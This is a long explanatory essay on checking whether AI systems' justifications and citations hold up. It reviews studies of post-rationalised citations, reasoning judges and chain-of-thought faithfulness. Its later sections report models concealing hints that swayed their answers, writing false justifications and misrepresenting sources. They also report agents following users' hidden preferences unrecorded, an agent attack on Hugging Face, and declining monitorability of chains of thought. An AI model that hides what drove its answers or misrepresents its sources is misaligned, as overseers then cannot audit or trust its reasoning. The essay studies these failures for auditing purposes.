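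To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages each, and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document, where it had no factual context.
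3. They asked the question again and counted how often the model cited the altered document for that phrase.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was picked at random, 57% when the model had treated it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. This suggests that the model often chose its citations by matching words.

The test does not fully support the claim in the paper's introduction that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. The 57% is how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to induce a citation, and its ordinary citations may be more faithful. The test also covered only one model, from 2024, and adding text to a document may itself change how a model arrives at its answer.

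An auditor who can rerun the system can check more directly by changing the fact itself, an approach based on another condition in the paper. If the auditor changes the number of crashes in the police file from 28 to 34 and the system still writes 28 and cites the file, it must have taken the number from somewhere else.

The police file supports the count whether or not the system used it, so the council may not care which is true. But if the system writes its conclusion first and then searches for passages that agree, it is unlikely to find the ones that don't.

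### What the justification leaves out

Omissions are the hardest fault to find because the auditor has to work out what else the system could have found and whether it would have made a difference, while the other checks start from something the system wrote. Citation recall doesn't detect them, despite its name, because it covers only the statements in the answer. A reply that gave the two police counts and ignored the similar roads could score 100% on both recall and precision, even though it breaks the requirement of total evidence.

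CiteVQA can measure missing evidence because its designers chose the documents and listed what each question requires. No such list exists for the open web. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, ReportBench addresses this by working backwards from published academic surveys, which it uses as its reference standard. An auditor could count how many of a published survey's sources an agent missed. But that survey may itself be incomplete, and there is probably no published survey about the council's road.

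What a system can disclose about any question is its search log. This should list each query, the results it returned, the pages the system opened and those it cited. An invented log for the speed-limit reply might contain:

| Query | Results | Opened | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lower speed limit prevented crashes" | 40 | 5 | 2 |
| "benefits of lower speed limits" | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| "injury crashes on this road" | 3 | 1 | 1 |

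Two of the queries are worded as if lower limits work, and none covers other roads. The auditor can now run the missing search, which is far easier than guessing what is missing from a finished reply.

The log also shows what kind of omission occurred. If the system never searched for similar roads, its search was too narrow. If it searched and found nothing, the council may need to collect the data itself. If it opened a page with the counts of 400 and 290 but left them out, the auditor has good reason to distrust its other choices. The software that runs the searches should write the log, because a model asked to recall its searches could leave some out or invent others.

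A log cannot replace citations. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that current records of what a research agent did often don't show which source supports which claim. It calls for linking each key claim to specific evidence and keeping contradictions visible in the records. An auditor needs those links to check what the system wrote, and needs the log to look for what it left out.

We would need an experiment to find out how many more omissions auditors catch with a log than without one. Reading a log takes time, especially if an agent has made 150 tool calls. Even a complete log covers only what a search could reach. If the neighbouring council keeps its crash counts only on paper, the auditor will have to phone and ask for them.

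## Checking that the conclusion follows

After finding the counts of 40 and 28 in the police file, the auditor still has to decide whether each conclusion follows from what comes before it. If a justification has twenty inference steps, each 98% likely to be correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To raise that to 95%, each step would have to be correct about 99.7% of the time.

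Real errors tend to cluster, because one misreading can spoil several later steps. If we don't assume that errors are independent, the chance of a faultless justification could be anywhere from 60%, if no justification ever contains more than one error, to 98%, if errors always occur together. If step 14 fails, every conclusion that doesn't depend on it still stands, but the auditor can't identify those conclusions from a single mark for the whole text.

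The last step of a justification needs its own check, because a model can do the working correctly and still report the wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that counted the r's in "strawberry" by listing the letters and keeping a running total. When the working grew long, the model still counted correctly but reported 6, and later 8, instead of 3. In related tests on small models, repeating a needed fact at intervals up to the question raised one model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. Designers could repeat the evidence next to the step that uses it.

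Checkers make mistakes too. One that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps will reject something in 64% of faultless twenty-step justifications.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a program that labels how a conclusion relates to a set of premises. The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means that the premises don't settle whether the conclusion is true. Given the two police counts, a good classifier should label "crashes fell by 30%" as entailment and "crashes rose" as contradiction.

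A strict classifier should label both "the lower limit prevented crashes" and "the road has a cycle lane" as neutral, even though the first is at least a reasonable guess from the counts and the second is unrelated to them. Most of what people ask AI systems for, such as causes, diagnoses and forecasts, involves inferences that are reasonable but could be wrong, and a strict classifier would reject nearly all of them. A looser classifier, trained on readers' judgments of what follows, might accept the causal claim because many readers would.

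A classifier is more useful when the justification states its warrant, the rule that links the evidence to the conclusion. For example, the premises might include the rule that if crashes fall after a speed limit is lowered, and traffic has not changed, the lower limit prevented crashes. The classifier can then check whether the premises meet both conditions. People who study roads still have to judge whether the rule is true.

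### Searching backwards for support

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, add a fourth label, "implied", for weaker, abductive support. They then check whether the links in a response lead back to its starting point:

1. Software splits the response into segments and puts the question or case file in front as the first segment.
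2. A language model takes small sets of earlier segments and labels the link from each set to a later segment.
3. Software drops the neutral links, and any implied links whose premises are too far back in the text. It keeps contradictions as evidence against a segment.
4. For each segment, software searches backwards. The segment needs at least one set that supports it, and every member of that set needs support of its own, all the way back to the first segment.

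A segment is "supported" if the search succeeds and "unsupported" if it has links but none leads all the way back. A segment with no usable links is an "orphan".

Suppose the council's system produces these segments:

- **A:** The police file, with counts of 40 and 28.
- **B:** Crashes fell by 30%.
- **C:** Traffic did not change.
- **D:** The lower limit prevented crashes.
- **E:** A lower limit would prevent crashes on Mill Lane too.

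According to the model, A entails B, B and C together imply D, and D implies E. B is therefore supported, but C is not, because nothing in the file mentions traffic. Since D depends on C, and E depends on D, they are unsupported too. The auditor now knows that D and E depend on a traffic count that nobody has produced.

But suppose the model also labels B alone as implying D. D needs only one route of support, so D and E both become supported and the traffic assumption no longer appears in the audit. A single lenient label can reverse the result even when the search makes no mistakes.

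To test the method on realistic material, Kohli and colleagues took 40 real cases from children's urology. A small language model recommended the next step in each case and gave its reasons. Two physicians labelled the 305 resulting segments, and the researchers counted a segment as sound only if it was clearly correct, so hedged and partly true segments counted as problematic. The published rates imply 160 sound segments and 145 problematic ones, which gives these counts:

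| Method | Sound segments accepted | Problematic segments accepted | Sound share of accepted segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 160 | 145 | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B judges each segment directly | 152 | 115 | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B labels links, then the search decides | 84 | 52 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges each segment directly | 144 | 86 | 63% |

The search more than halved the number of problematic segments that GPT-OSS-120B accepted, but it also rejected nearly half of the sound ones. Kohli and colleagues report this as an improvement in "balanced F1" from 0.34 to 0.58. That score is the harmonic mean of the share of sound segments accepted and the share of problematic segments rejected, so a judge that accepts nearly everything scores very low, while a coin toss would score 0.50. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly, accepted 60 more sound segments than the search did,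 and about the same share of the segments it accepted were sound. On 100 difficult maths problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored higher as a direct judge (0.68) than with the search (0.63).

These results are too weak for an auditor to use the search to decide which statements to trust, but its labels can still show where support is missing. In one case, the patient had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urinary opening, and the model recommended reassurance and no further imaging. The physician thought the patient needed further assessment and follow-up imaging. The search had labeled the recommendation "unsupported" and a claim about discomfort resolving by itself an "orphan".

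Orphans made up 38 to 46% of the medical segments, compared with 26 to 32% in maths. One reason may be that the search accepts only the case file as a starting point. A general rule of medicine doesn't follow from one patient's file, so the search may mark it as an orphan even if it is in every textbook. An auditor should therefore treat an orphan as a claim that needs a source, not as an error.

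### Hiding the cited passages

Karim and colleagues also propose a test of whether the cited passages justify the confidence that a system claims. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the passages support a step. It does this once with the passages visible and once with a placeholder in their place. The test uses three probabilities:

- *o* is the system's stated confidence in the step.
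- *p*₀ is the verifier's probability with the passages hidden.
- *p*₁ is the verifier's probability with the passages visible.

It compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. In bits, the divergence of *a* from *b* is:

D(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The information needed is D(o‖p₀), and the information supplied is D(p₁‖p₀). If the passages supply less than the step needs, the step is "under-budget".

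Suppose the system says it is 95% confident that the lower limit prevented crashes. The verifier gives 50% with the police file hidden and 70% with it visible:

- Needed: 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.71 bits
- Supplied: 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.12 bits

The file supplies about a sixth of the information that the stated confidence requires. The system should find better evidence or claim less confidence.

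In this example, the auditor could have reached the same verdict without the formulas by comparing 70% with 95%. The divergence grows as *a* moves away from *p*₀, so if *o* and *p*₁ are both above *p*₀, a step passes exactly when *p*₁ is at least as high as *o*. The hidden-passage result matters more when the verifier is 95% confident both with and without the file. The step then needs 0 bits and receives 0 bits, so it passes although the file contributed nothing. An auditor should therefore check the number of bits supplied as well as the verdict.

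The divergence also ignores direction. A passage that lowers the verifier's probability from 50% to 5% supplies 0.71 bits, exactly what a claim made with 95% confidence needs, even though the passage is evidence against the claim. In the full procedure, the verifier also labels each step as entailed, contradicted or neither, which should catch this error. Anyone who uses only the formulas would need to add such a check.

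In their experiments, Karim and colleagues used a fixed target of 75% instead of the system's stated confidence. On an artificial task with about 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of filler between a fact and the question about it, 99.5% of the answers that passed were correct, as were 63.7% of the flagged answers. On a reading-comprehension test, the figures were 83.3% and 61.5%, and only 21% of answers passed. Since most flagged answers were correct, a flag is a reason to check an answer more closely rather than reject it.

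For the reading test, the researchers hid the evidence in four ways and required an answer to pass under all of them, in case the placeholder affected the verifier. This doesn't help if the verifier accepts claims too easily. If "28 crashes after the change" is enough to make it 95% confident in the causal claim, the claim will pass however the researchers hide the file.

### Scoring the warrant

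The search and the hidden-passage test don't examine the rule a step relies on. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write down this rule, called the warrant, and then score it. The paper applies this method to peer reviews, in which researchers assess each other's papers. In one example, a reviewer rejects a paper because many studies have already examined its topic. The warrant would be that journals and conferences don't accept papers on well-studied topics, a rule many researchers would dispute.

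This approach requires models that can write warrants. In *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024) gave GPT-4 short arguments followed by the words "According to Toulmin model". GPT-4 named a claim, grounds and a warrant in at least 99% of its replies. Mori and colleagues report that two experts found 61.7% of GPT-4's warrants acceptable, compared with 45.5% of those written by people.

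An acceptable warrant had to be relevant, non-trivial, and necessary for the inference, and it had to explain the whole link. It did not have to be true, so the experts could accept a warrant they disagreed with. The result suggests that GPT-4 could often identify the assumptions an argument depends on, which is useful to an auditor, but judging whether those assumptions are right is a separate task.

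WarrantScore extends an earlier measure, SubstanScore, which multiplies the share of a review's claims that have evidence by the number of words in the review. For each claim with evidence, Mori and colleagues have one model write a warrant and a second decide whether it is acceptable, with up to three attempts. A third model rates the warrant's plausibility from 1 to 4, and the claim's score is that rating divided by 4. A claim without evidence scores 0. WarrantScore is the average score over all claims, multiplied by the number of words in the review.

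For example, a 300-word review might make four claims and give evidence for three. If the warrants for those three are rated 4, 2 and 1, the claims score 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the claim without evidence scores 0. The average is about 0.44 and the WarrantScore is about 131, while the SubstanScore is 225.

A claim should lose marks when no acceptable warrant can be found for it. Instead, if all three attempts to produce one fail, the claim scores 1, because the method falls back on SubstanScore's assumption that evidence always supports its claim. In the example, this would raise the weakest of the three claims from 0.25 to 1 and the review's score from 131 to 188.

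Mori and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of how well reviewers backed up their claims. On 50 reviews, WarrantScore had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings, and SubstanScore 0.70. But word count alone reached 0.77, and replacing the model's ratings with random ones still gave 0.79. On a second collection of 509 reviews, WarrantScore reached 0.27 and word count 0.33. These figures give little reason to think that judging the warrants added much.

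Multiplying the warrant rating by word count also rewards padding. When the researchers appended a summary to each of 1,000 reviews, the average WarrantScore rose from 105 to 175, although the summaries added no new points. The average warrant rating before multiplication barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.27. An auditor who uses this method should leave out the word count and report the warrants themselves, so that people can dispute them.

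### Full marks for a bad argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, score the form of an argument instead of its content. (Their TRACE is unrelated to Chang and Chang's record format of the same name.) A small classifier gives each sentence in a model's chain of thought one or more labels. Six are Toulmin's parts, and the other two, "monitoring" and "evaluation", are for sentences in which the model comments on its own thinking. The score is:

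TRACE = 0.7V + 0.3C

V measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations. C scores the transitions between sentences as ½((good − bad)/total + 1), where "good" and "bad" are the counts of each kind. Going from evidence to a claim is good, and going from monitoring to a qualifier is bad.

The score doesn't measure whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. In the speed-limit reply, "Injury crashes fell from 40 to 28. The lower limit prevented crashes" is evidence followed by a claim. Both labels are on the approved list and the only transition is good, so V, C and the total score are all 1. If the system adds "presumably" to the claim, that sentence's match with the approved list drops to 0.5 and the total to 0.825 at most. Yet Toulmin included qualifiers because careful arguers need them, and US intelligence analysts have to state their uncertainty.

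Kim and Yang tested seven models on 39 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found a correlation of 0.74 between a model's average TRACE score on a benchmark and its accuracy. This may partly reflect difficulty, because models probably hedge more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. Individual correct answers scored on average only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than incorrect ones, depending on the subject. The score can still help in training. When Kim and Yang added it to the reward for a small model, its accuracy on school maths problems was 84.7%, compared with 77.9% without the score.

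The classifier is also least reliable on warrants, the part an auditor most needs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of warrants it finds with the share of its warrant labels that are right, was 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.82 for qualifiers. Warrants are often only implied, whereas qualifiers contain obvious words like "probably". Kim and Yang say that the measure doesn't check facts and that fluent reasoning from a false premise can score well.

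### Right verdicts for different reasons

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, examine content as well as form. They used 84 false health claims from a collection called MISSCIPLUS. Each claim cites a real study but misrepresents it, and an expert on the fact-checking site HealthFeedback had explained what was wrong. The collection sorts such errors into nine fallacies. The three most common can be illustrated with the council's road:

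- **Fallacy of exclusion:** leaving out evidence that matters, such as similar roads where crashes also fell.
- **Causal oversimplification:** crediting the lower limit alone when a bypass also opened.
- **Hasty generalisation:** concluding from one road that lower limits prevent crashes everywhere.

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B each read the studies, gave a verdict on every claim and explained it. GPT-5 then split the explanations into reasoning paths, which the paper calls sub-graphs. Each path contains context from the study, a finding, a premise about how the claim distorts the study, and a fallacy label. For example, the context might be that the study followed hospital patients, the finding that a drug helped them, the premise that the claim extends this to healthy people, and the label "hasty generalisation".

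A path matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and its other parts had roughly the same meaning. Paths that did not match could still pass three further tests:

- **Grounding:** Does the study support each part of the path? GPT-5 wrote five questions about each part, and answered them once from the path and once from the study. One of the researchers compared the answers.
- **Relevance:** Does the path address what the claim says?
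- **Sufficiency:** If the parts are true, are they enough to show that the claim is incorrect?

The three models under test also judged relevance and sufficiency, on a scale from 0 to 2. A path needed a combined score of 2 on both. These are the results when the models received the full study and detailed instructions, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
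|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, averaged over three runs | 74.6% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
| Claims on which the reasoning matched the expert's | 32.1% | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| Reasoning paths examined | 158 | 127 | 84 |
| Matched the expert's | 30 | 13 | 10 |
| Differed but passed all three tests | 99 | 89 | 63 |
| Failed grounding | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Failed relevance or sufficiency | 19 | 14 | 6 |
| Share accepted | 81.6% | 80.3% | 86.9% |

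GPT-5 matched the experts on 32.1% of claims, yet 81.6% of its paths were acceptable. The first figure covers all 84 claims, including those on which GPT-5 gave the wrong verdict, while the second covers only paths from explanations with the right verdict. Most of the accepted paths differ from the expert's. For a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert had identified a hasty generalisation. The model identified this too, but also found that the claim left out relevant evidence. The path based on that omission passed every test.

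Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest share of accepted paths and by far the fewest correct verdicts. A council that looked only at accepted explanations would never see the false claims Claude let through.

The verdicts are an even poorer measure of how the models used evidence. When the researchers withheld the studies, GPT-5 called 84.9% of the claims incorrect, Qwen 82.1% and Claude 76.6%, and all three did worse when given a study. The models may have recognised the claims, or they may tend to reject health claims that sound dubious. Because every claim in the collection is false, a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding true claims.

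### How far to trust a model's judgement

All of these methods rely on a model's opinion about whether something follows, expressed as a link label, a probability or a warrant rating. In the fact-checking study, GPT-5 wrote the explanations, divided them into paths, wrote the grounding questions and helped to judge the results. The judges were also given the verdict, "incorrect", and told to assume that each part of the path was valid. They never judged an argument for a wrong verdict, so the study reports the 81.6% without measuring how often they accept bad reasoning.

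In the urology cases, the eight models that Kohli and colleagues tested as direct judges accepted between 57% and 96% of the problematic segments. Medical recommendations and fact-checks are different tasks, and newer models may judge better, but the result is a good reason to measure this rate before relying on a judge.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 40% of bad steps independently, a majority will accept about 35%. If they all accept the same bad steps, the majority will still accept 40%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap.

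Human checks have limits too. In the fact-checking study, one researcher rechecked only the parts that had failed grounding, and knew which model had written each path. This recheck could only raise the share of grounded paths, which rose from 49.6% to 81.1% for Qwen.

Agreement with experts is useful evidence that a model's reasoning makes sense to people who know the subject. But HealthFeedback's experts wrote for the public, so they may have described only the main fault in a claim. The study also used only one review per claim, so it doesn't measure how often two experts would agree. GPT-5's 32.1% would be close to the best anyone could expect if two experts matched each other on 40% of the claims, but poor if they matched on 90%.

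A model can also match an expert because it has read the expert's review. Ghafoor and colleagues tested models on ten newer claims, and 64.7% of GPT-5's reasoning matched the experts', compared with 11.8% of Qwen's. This suggests that GPT-5 wasn't just repeating reviews it remembered, though ten claims is a very small sample. Agreement also proves little when the experts share an error, as they did about glucose in spinal fluid.

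Planting faults would test a judge more directly. Researchers could take steps that experts accept and introduce a known fault into some of them, for instance by changing a traffic count so that a bypass explains the whole fall in crashes. A good judge should accept the original step and reject the altered one. If it accepts both versions of a step, it is probably responding to the wording. The test also needs plenty of sound steps, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

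Until someone has tested a judge in this way, the council will get more from it by asking for critical questions than for a verdict, because an auditor can use the traffic counters to answer "Did traffic on this road change?" but has nothing to check if the judge only says that the conclusion follows.

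## Whether a good justification must report how the answer was reached

An auditor can compare the crash counts with the police file, and ask whether traffic on the road changed, without knowing how the system arrived at its answer. This suggests a short argument that a good justification need not describe the process behind it:

1. The user wants to know whether to believe the claim.
2. Support is a relation between the evidence and the claim.
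3. An auditor can check that relation without knowing what process produced the answer.

If all three premises hold, a justification can be good without being faithful, meaning its stated reasons need not match what produced the output.

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how scientists reach an idea from how they defend it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake seizing its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring, which chemists accepted because it explained the compounds that benzene forms. The same distinction applies in Bowers and Ludäscher's framework for certificates, since a valid certificate proves that a number is prime even if the program found the certificate by luck.

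### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend a similar separation for decisions. They rely on the distinction between the motivating reasons a person acts on and the normative reasons that count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he may have a blood-borne disease and knows that the transfusion service will test for it. This explains why he gave blood, but he had no good reason to do so, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting any patient at risk.

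One argument is that popular explanation software is meant to reveal a model's motivating reasons, the ones that actually produced its answer, but can't. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to a complex model's behaviour around a single loan applicant, and the formula would be different for the next applicant. On this view, a justification needs only normative reasons, the ones that support the answer, and people can assess those without examining the inside of the model. Appeal courts already work this way. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion, and doesn't ask whether the trial judge tends to favour the police because of a past career as a prosecutor.

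However, the first premise fits decisions badly. Babic and colleagues imagine a patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed 57th in a queue for kidneys. Tom wants to know whether his place is fair, not whether to believe that he is 57th, and its fairness may depend on how the algorithm chose it. In their example, the first 50 places go to White patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to healthy Black patients in their twenties. This order is hard to justify, but someone might try if coin tosses had decided every place. Coin tosses would produce that split only about once in 10²⁹ queues, so anyone who claimed they had been used would need good evidence. Babic and colleagues don't settle when a fair process is enough, though they think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs.

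A defender of the argument can accept this by widening the first premise. Some claims, such as "we drew the queue by lot", are about processes and need evidence of the process, such as a record of the draw. The claim that a lower speed limit prevented crashes is about a road, so the council can assess it without a record of how the claim was reached.

Babic and colleagues also doubt that machines should write justifications for decisions at all, because facts alone can't determine which moral principle should take priority. This objection is much weaker when the claim is about crashes.

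### Evidence chosen to fit the answer

The second premise is true of the evidence in front of the auditor. On Carnap's account, the counts of 40 and 28 support the claim to the same degree whoever collected them. But the system selected that evidence. If it is biased towards lower limits, it may open only reports that favour them. Every passage it cites will then support the claim, but the justification will violate the requirement of total evidence.

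One reply is that the auditor needs a search log, not a record of the system's thinking. The log shows which searches are missing, whatever the reason. This is a good reply, but a log can't show which analyses a coding agent would have chosen if the data had looked different. Gunsilius and colleagues had to rerun the agent to estimate that. An auditor therefore sometimes does need facts about the process, but reruns can supply them without the agent's own account.

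An account of how the answer was reached can also make a fault harder to see. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports tests in which models had to stay faithful to a source. In 65.1% of its chains of thought on documents classed as "opposing sources", Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then misrepresented it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and then misrepresent the document without comment. Someone who read only Claude's chain of thought would see apparently responsible reasoning. An auditor who compared the output with the source would find both models' misrepresentations without reading either chain of thought.

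### When the auditor can't finish the check

The third premise holds completely for a certificate of primality, because the checker can finish by computing a few powers. An auditor of the speed-limit claim can never fully finish, because there may be a defeater nobody has thought of, or a relevant report among the hundreds that the system skimmed. At some point the auditor stops and relies on the system not to have missed or hidden anything important.

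In a footnote, Babic and colleagues allow one exception to their rule about motives, for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. The bribe matters because appeal courts usually accept the trial judge's findings of fact, such as whether a witness was credible. If an appeal judge could check everything in the ruling, the bribe would make no difference to whether the ruling was right. An auditor who takes part of a justification on trust has the same reason to ask about the system that produced it.

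A defender can answer that trust may rest on a track record, as it does with many medicines. Babic and colleagues say that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is both reliable and justifiable, and tests can measure reliability without anyone reading the model's reasoning.

But a track record covers only questions like those in the tests. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that when an agent gets the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence, its reliability on new problems remains unknown. They also found that agents often couldn't repeat their successes. In two domains, working out molecular structures from spectra and identifying ions in solution, the chance that all four to six attempts at a task would succeed was below 5%, so one correct answer there is weak evidence that the next will be correct. However, they found this by running repeated trials, which would have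 shown the same thing even if the agents had written no reasoning.

### Audits that ask about causes

Some audits examine how a system reached its decision rather than whether the decision can be justified. Suppose a lender's system refuses a loan and cites the applicant's low income. The income figure is accurate, and low income is a legitimate reason to refuse. An auditor who suspects that the applicant's ethnic background determined the decision cannot test that suspicion by checking the income. The stated reason may be a good normative reason for the refusal and still have played no part in it.

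Even here, the auditor may not need the system's own account, because they can change the applicant's background, leave everything else the same, and run the system again. This requires knowing which factor to vary, and it works badly for hidden aims, because nobody can list them all or simply repeat an agent's actions on a live network. Developers therefore also use software that reads agents' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said its monitoring system would probably have caught its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, if the system had been running at the time.

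| What the audit asks | What can answer it | Whether it needs a faithful account |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support this claim? | The sources, the inference steps and the search log | No |
| Will the system be right about similar questions? | Tests with known answers | No, though one would help with unfamiliar questions |
| Did a forbidden factor affect the decision? | Reruns with that factor changed | Only if the auditor can't rerun the system or doesn't know what to vary |
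| Does an agent have a hidden aim? | Its actions and its chain of thought | Yes, as far as the auditor relies on the chain of thought |
| Where in its reasoning did a model go wrong? | Its chain of thought, or tests that alter it | Yes, unless such tests are available |

The council's question about its road is in the first row. A regulator or a developer often has questions from the last three rows, where it matters a great deal how faithfully current models report the way they reached an answer.

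### Planted hints

In the usual test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's chain of thought acknowledges it. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they use questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and the hint points to a wrong answer. The score is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. If the model switches on 40 questions and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence on 10 of them, the score is 25%.

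In a 2025 test by the AI developer Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites both figures and repeats the test, with the same six kinds of hint, on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The rate at which these models mentioned hints they had used ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did.

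The low scores of 2025 are therefore not typical of every reasoning model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had already found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues much more often than other models. But the scores also depend on how researchers classify cases. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

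Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logical puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Training can also make omission worse. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of disclosing that they had used the hints.

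Users rarely read the chain of thought, and those who read only the answer usually won't learn that a hint changed it. A keyword search by Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that answers are shorter and leave out most of what the thinking contains.

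### Incomplete or unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not make a chain of thought unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of numerical operations, so any readable account of it has to omit things. A chain might be incomplete but accurate about every factor it mentions.

Their experiments used three small models, with some repeated on two larger ones. In the small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. The researchers then examined such chains in other ways:

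- **Deleting the chain.** They replaced the whole chain with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the chain had mattered. For one small model and one kind of hint, 60% of the supposedly unfaithful chains passed this test, though many other settings gave much lower figures.
- **Unlearning a step.** They adjusted the model's parameters so that it forgot one step of its reasoning, and checked whether its answer changed. For the same small model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that mattered.
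- **Swapping the chain.** They gave the model the original question, without the hint, together with the chain it had written when it saw the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% with its original chain and 40% with the swapped one. The hint has then added 30 points through the chain alone, even if the chain never mentions it.

The third test found this kind of effect in all three small models when the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion. These results are good evidence that chains of thought often help to produce the answer.

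They are less reassuring for someone auditing for bias. Suppose a model sees the professor's opinion, invents chemistry to support it, and then reaches the professor's answer because of that chemistry. Its chain could pass all three tests because it did affect the answer, but a reader would never learn that the preference came from the professor's opinion. For this auditor, that omission is the fault, whether we call it unfaithfulness or incompleteness. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of what models report.

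They also had the models write many chains for each question. With 16 chains, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one of the small models and below 50% for the other two. Adding chains hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or was a pattern of black squares. A rate near 90% across 16 chains can come from a low rate per chain. If one chain in eight mentions the hint, 16 chains will include at least one mention about 88% of the time, but an auditor who reads a single chain will miss the hint seven times out of eight.

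The measurements of hint mentions are rough. The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged and found only 31% of the real mentions. The researchers repeated the first two tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Preferences in the mailbox

In most of these tests the hint is in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model also sees material that reveals the user's politics. This appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as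 emails and browsing history.

The researchers measured how often an answer followed the user's preference while the chain of thought never recorded a decision to do so. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose chain records the decision, the rate is:

U = F(1 − V)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of their chains say so, U is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

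For every model, V was lower when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and lower for raw material than for a summary. The gap between the user's message and a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A second AI judge gave higher values of V for every model, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the main findings were the same.

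An answer can also match a preference by coincidence. To limit this, Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the same model took no firm side without the cue. They did not test whether the chain of thought caused the answer.

If the council's system can read a councillor's emails, and they show that she campaigned for the lower limit, its answer may favour her view with no mention of this in the justification. The search log would at least show that the system had opened the mailbox. An auditor could then rerun the question with the mailbox blocked and compare the answers.

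### Reasoning that newer models don't write down

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have reached an answer. If so, chains may become less informative as models learn to do more without them. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, and a much larger range of tasks that it can complete without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but still describes the model's chains as legible and informative.

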